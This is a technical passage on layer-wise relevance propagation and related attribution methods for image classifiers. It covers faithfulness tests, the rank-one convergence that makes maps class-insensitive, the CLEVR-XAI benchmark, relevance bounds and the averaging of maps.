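LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on VGG-16, but on ConvNeXt-Tiny the rank correlation between the two methods' maps was only 0.12. For LRP-0, Gibaru and Nyiri treat GELU units differently from the gradient and hold the standard deviation in each normalisation layer constant.

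| Method | Faithfulness on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.063 |
| LRP-0 | 0.216 |
| Repaired z+ | 0.216 |
| Activity-based weights | 0.249 |

Gradient×Input does poorly on both networks. LRP-0 is identical to it on VGG-16 and so scores equally low there, but ties with the repaired z+ rule on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A ranking of rules from VGG-16 therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to newer architectures. The original z+ rule leaves a median of 45% of the logit unexplained on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

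Another test kept only the 10% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance and replaced the rest with a blurred copy of the photograph. With the repaired z+ rule, ConvNeXt-Tiny still recognised 41% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. With the activity-based weights it recognised 47%, which rose to 53% when Gibaru and Nyiri rescaled each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1 before using them as weights. A map scores well on this test if it covers enough of the object for the network to recognise it, which is different from showing how the network reached its classification.

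### Which hidden channels carry a region

The same flow of relevance can show which hidden units connect a part of the image to the output. Let M be a set of inputs, and let q_j be the fraction of neuron j's relevance that ends in M. Then q is 1 for the inputs in M and 0 for the others, and one forward pass gives the rest:

q_j = Σ_i K_ij q_i.

Neuron j carries relevance R_j q_j for the region. If relevance in the example network starts from y₂ = 4, with z+ used at the output and w² in the first layer, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ have relevances 3 and 1. They pass fractions 0.2 and 0.9 of these to x₂. The relevance of x₂ is therefore 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.5, of which 0.6 comes through h₁ and 0.9 through h₂.

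Gibaru and Nyiri applied this to 200 pet photographs in which VGG-16 predicted a cat or dog breed and both the head and the body were clearly visible. The head covered a median of 21% of the image and received 51% of the pixel relevance under z+. Per unit of area, it received 2.5 times as much as the body. Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. The ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body had only three in common.

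The activity-based weights gave a similar but more diffuse result. The head received 2.1 times as much relevance per unit of area as the body, and 31 channels carried half of its relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that these figures describe the flow under a chosen rule and do not test the units' causal role. One would have to switch off those 24 channels to learn whether the prediction depends on them.

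### How the class can disappear from the map

The last column of the VGG-16 table shows that, under every rule except LRP-0, the maps for the top class and the runner-up rank the pixels almost identically, even though the two backward passes start from different outputs.

Sixt and colleagues explained this in 2020 by writing the backward pass as a product of matrices. If K⁽¹⁾ is the kernel of the first layer, K⁽ᴸ⁾ that of the last, and s the start vector, the map is

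R = K⁽¹⁾ K⁽²⁾ … K⁽ᴸ⁾ s.

Column j of a kernel lists the shares that neuron j sends to the neurons below it. Under z+, no entry is negative.

Multiplying two matrices A and B gives a matrix whose columns are weighted sums of the columns of A, with weights from B. If no entry is negative, each new column lies between the old ones. With every further matrix, the columns tend to move closer together in direction, until they are all nearly proportional to one vector c. A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Applying it to the start vector gives

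cγᵀs = (γᵀs) c.

The number γᵀs depends on the class, but c does not, so the start condition affects only the scale and possibly the sign of the map.

Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 1/4 to the other.

| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
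| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Each layer halves the difference between the classes. The process is the same as in a Markov chain that gradually forgets its starting state.

The theorem of Sixt and colleagues covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. It excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. The first layer of the example network falls under this exception because its columns are orthogonal under z+. h₁ sends all its relevance to x₁ and h₂ sends all its relevance to x₂, so the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1). This layer therefore doesn't reduce the difference between the classes.

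A trained network has a finite number of layers, so the theorem predicts a tendency rather than complete convergence. The tendency is strongest in fully connected layers. In a convolutional layer with 1 × 1 windows, relevance can't move between locations, so the columns converge separately at each location. Overlapping windows mix the locations, but more slowly than a fully connected layer does. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, however, work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations, so a few successive layers with 3 × 3 windows reach across the whole image.

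Negative shares can prevent convergence. Under LRP-0, the matrix of relevance shares for the example network's first layer has columns (4/3, −1/3) and (−2, 3). A difference of (1, −1) between two hidden relevance vectors becomes (10/3, −10/3) at the inputs, so this layer enlarges the difference between the classes. However, negative shares do not guarantee this, because a matrix in which every column is (2, −1) also has rank one and would remove the difference. Whether relevance under the αβ rule still depends on the class therefore has to be measured.

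### Tests of class dependence

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on three networks, using 200 images for each: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small colour photographs. They placed two random relevance vectors in an upper layer, propagated both downward, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means the two vectors have become proportional.

The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method tested except LRP-0, DeepLIFT and, on VGG-16, the αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4. The usual setting, α = 2 and β = 1, converged despite its negative shares. Under z+, the median cosine exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so the problem isn't limited to very deep networks. Larger values of α and β could prevent convergence, but the maps became noisy.

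This test isolates the backward pass well, but random vectors may not resemble the relevances that two real classes produce. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The two maps were nearly identical for the methods that converged. For the other methods, the maps had structural similarities between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 means identical.

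A third test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, from the last layer down. Randomising an upper layer leaves the activations below it unchanged, so any change in the map must come from the backward pass. The maps of the converging methods hardly changed, even after several convolutional layers were randomised. A map that stays the same can't explain what those layers learned. A map that changes doesn't necessarily explain it either, since a noisy map would also change.

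The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues tested did not converge because it keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each influence the other at every layer. When they removed this influence, the two parts became independent products, and DeepLIFT converged too.

The 2026 class correlations agree with these results on VGG-16, but they have limits. The correlation uses absolute relevances, so it would be 1 even if one map were the exact negative of the other. It also compares only the order of the pixels, so a value of 1 doesn't show that the two maps are proportional, as they would be after complete convergence to rank one. Even a correct method might give similar maps when the runner-up class resembles the predicted one. The value of 0.76 for LRP-0 probably overstates how much its two maps share, because both are the gradient multiplied by the same pixel values.

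None of these points explains why all the other rules reach 1.00, but those rules' faithfulness scores are consistent with that result. If the maps for two classes order the pixels almost identically, the map for the wrong class should do nearly as well in the blurring test. Gibaru and Nyiri note that this test and the test of keeping only the top pixels both give high scores to maps that cover the object. In photographs with one main object, a map can cover the object without depending on the class.

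Sixt and colleagues say this helps explain why few people had noticed the problem. Popular image datasets usually have one labelled object per image, and it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. Sixt and colleagues also say the problem may not matter in every application. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local features can be enough to predict the disease, and there is little conflicting evidence for a map to separate.

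Retraining the network after removing pixels avoids testing it on damaged images, but doesn't reliably detect whether an attribution method ignores the later layers. Sixt and colleagues cite a study in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than random under such a test, although only Guided Backpropagation has this flaw.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply is to use a composite scheme, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and αβ below them. Sixt and colleagues found that changing the upper weights of VGG-16 does change the composite map, but mostly in local brightness. The upper layers could strengthen one region and weaken another, but couldn't select different details within a region.

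That may be enough to tell whether the network used the cat or the dog, but not which features of the cat mattered. On ResNet-50, the composite didn't even preserve the regional differences. This network has a single fully connected layer, and average pooling sends the same relevance vector to every location of the last convolutional layer. Contrastive starts also increase class sensitivity, but they don't change the convergence in the lower layers.

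Another reply is that the insensitivity is a form of robustness. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove that the size of αβ relevances has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights. They say this explains why randomising the upper layers has little effect on LRP maps.

The bound keeps the values moderate, but it doesn't explain why the pattern stays the same, because two maps within the same bound can highlight entirely different pixels. The rank-one argument explains the pattern directly, so the bound doesn't answer the objection that the map has lost information about the class.

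### Ground truth from CLEVR-XAI

Photographs don't come with a correct explanation to compare a map against, but the CLEVR-XAI benchmark of 2020 marks the objects that each question concerns. The localisation score in the VGG-16 comparison comes from this work.

On CLEVR images, z+ throughout the network had done better than a composite of αβ and LRP-ε, while on the pet photographs αβ did slightly better than z+. The two results don't directly conflict, because the composite also contained LRP-ε and the networks differ, but they aren't enough to rank the rules in general.

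A high score on CLEVR-XAI doesn't establish class sensitivity either. Sixt and Landgraf examined z+ maps on the same type of network, and those maps changed with the question but not with the answer. The benchmark can show that a map finds the object the question asks about, but not that the map explains why the network answered "red" instead of "blue".

### Bounds on relevance values

The bounds of Binder and colleagues apply to start vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1. Let P be the total positive relevance in a layer and N the absolute total of the negative relevance. Under the αβ rule, with α = 1 + β, the totals in the layer below satisfy

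P′ ≤ (1 + β)P + βN and N′ ≤ βP + (1 + β)N.

Positive relevance in the lower layer comes from positive relevance sent to positive contributions and from negative relevance sent to negative ones. The total N′ follows in the same way. Binder and colleagues conclude that after t layers

P ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ and N ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹.

For z+, where β = 0, all relevances lie between 0 and 1. For β = 1, the bounds are loose. In a network with 16 layers such as VGG-16, they allow values to range over 3 × 4¹⁵, or about 3.2 billion. Adding the two inequalities above gives a tighter limit,

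P′ + N′ ≤ (1 + 2β)(P + N),

which is the growth factor α + β from the earlier discussion of the αβ rule. It reduces the range to 3¹⁶, or about 43 million. The absolute total that Gibaru and Nyiri's figures imply for VGG-16 is only about 1.1 times the output, so neither bound describes what usually happens.

The γ rule has a similar bound under an extra condition, which with P_j and N_j for the positive and negative contributions to neuron j reads

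N_j < √γ · P_j, with γ > 1.

The condition keeps the denominator away from zero. It always holds at an active ReLU unit without a positive bias, because P_j is already larger than N_j there. It may fail in networks whose units can be negative. Binder and colleagues didn't check it in their experiments.

The corresponding bound for the plain gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. That product can be very large, and rescaling the weights changes it.

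### Averaging maps

Some users average the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, for example with different colours or added noise. If the value of a pixel's relevance always lies in a range of width w, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent copies m that keeps the average within a distance d of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = w² ln(2/δ) / (2d²).

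The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for every method, and only the constant w depends on the rule. Under z+, w is 1, so with 100 copies the error is guaranteed to be below 0.14 with 95% probability. But a 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, so the average relevance per pixel is only 0.00002. The inequality is correct, but at the sample sizes people use, it is too loose to give almost any information about single pixels.

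Binder and colleagues therefore also measured convergence on 1000 ImageNet images. For each image, they averaged the maps of two separate sets of altered copies and computed the distance between the two averages. The table covers sets of 100 copies with random changes in colour, brightness and contrast. It gives the median distance for the squared gradient divided by the median distance for LRP, so a ratio above 1 means the LRP averages were closer together.

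| Network | z+, raw maps | αβ with β = 1, raw maps | z+, maps of equal length | αβ with β = 1, maps of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 7671 | 2337 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 1796 | 279 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 78,109 | 10,678 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

Raw maps differ mostly in scale. Multiplying every map by 1000 multiplies the distance by 1000 without making the pattern any less stable. After Binder and colleagues scaled the averaged maps to equal length, z+ still did clearly better than the gradient, but αβ did only slightly better. With only 25 copies, αβ did slightly worse than the gradient on ResNet-50.

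The scaled comparison helps in choosing how many copies to average, but it can't show which rule explains the network better, because a map that ignores the upper layers has fewer ways to vary. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* contains faithfulness curves, which track the output as parts of the image are removed, starting with the most relevant. On all three networks, faithfulness got worse when β was too high or γ too low. On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, γ = 10 was too low in the example shown, while γ = 1000 gave a suitable map. Values of γ that work on a ReLU network may therefore be far too small for a transformer, where positive and negative contributions can cancel at units that still hold relevance.
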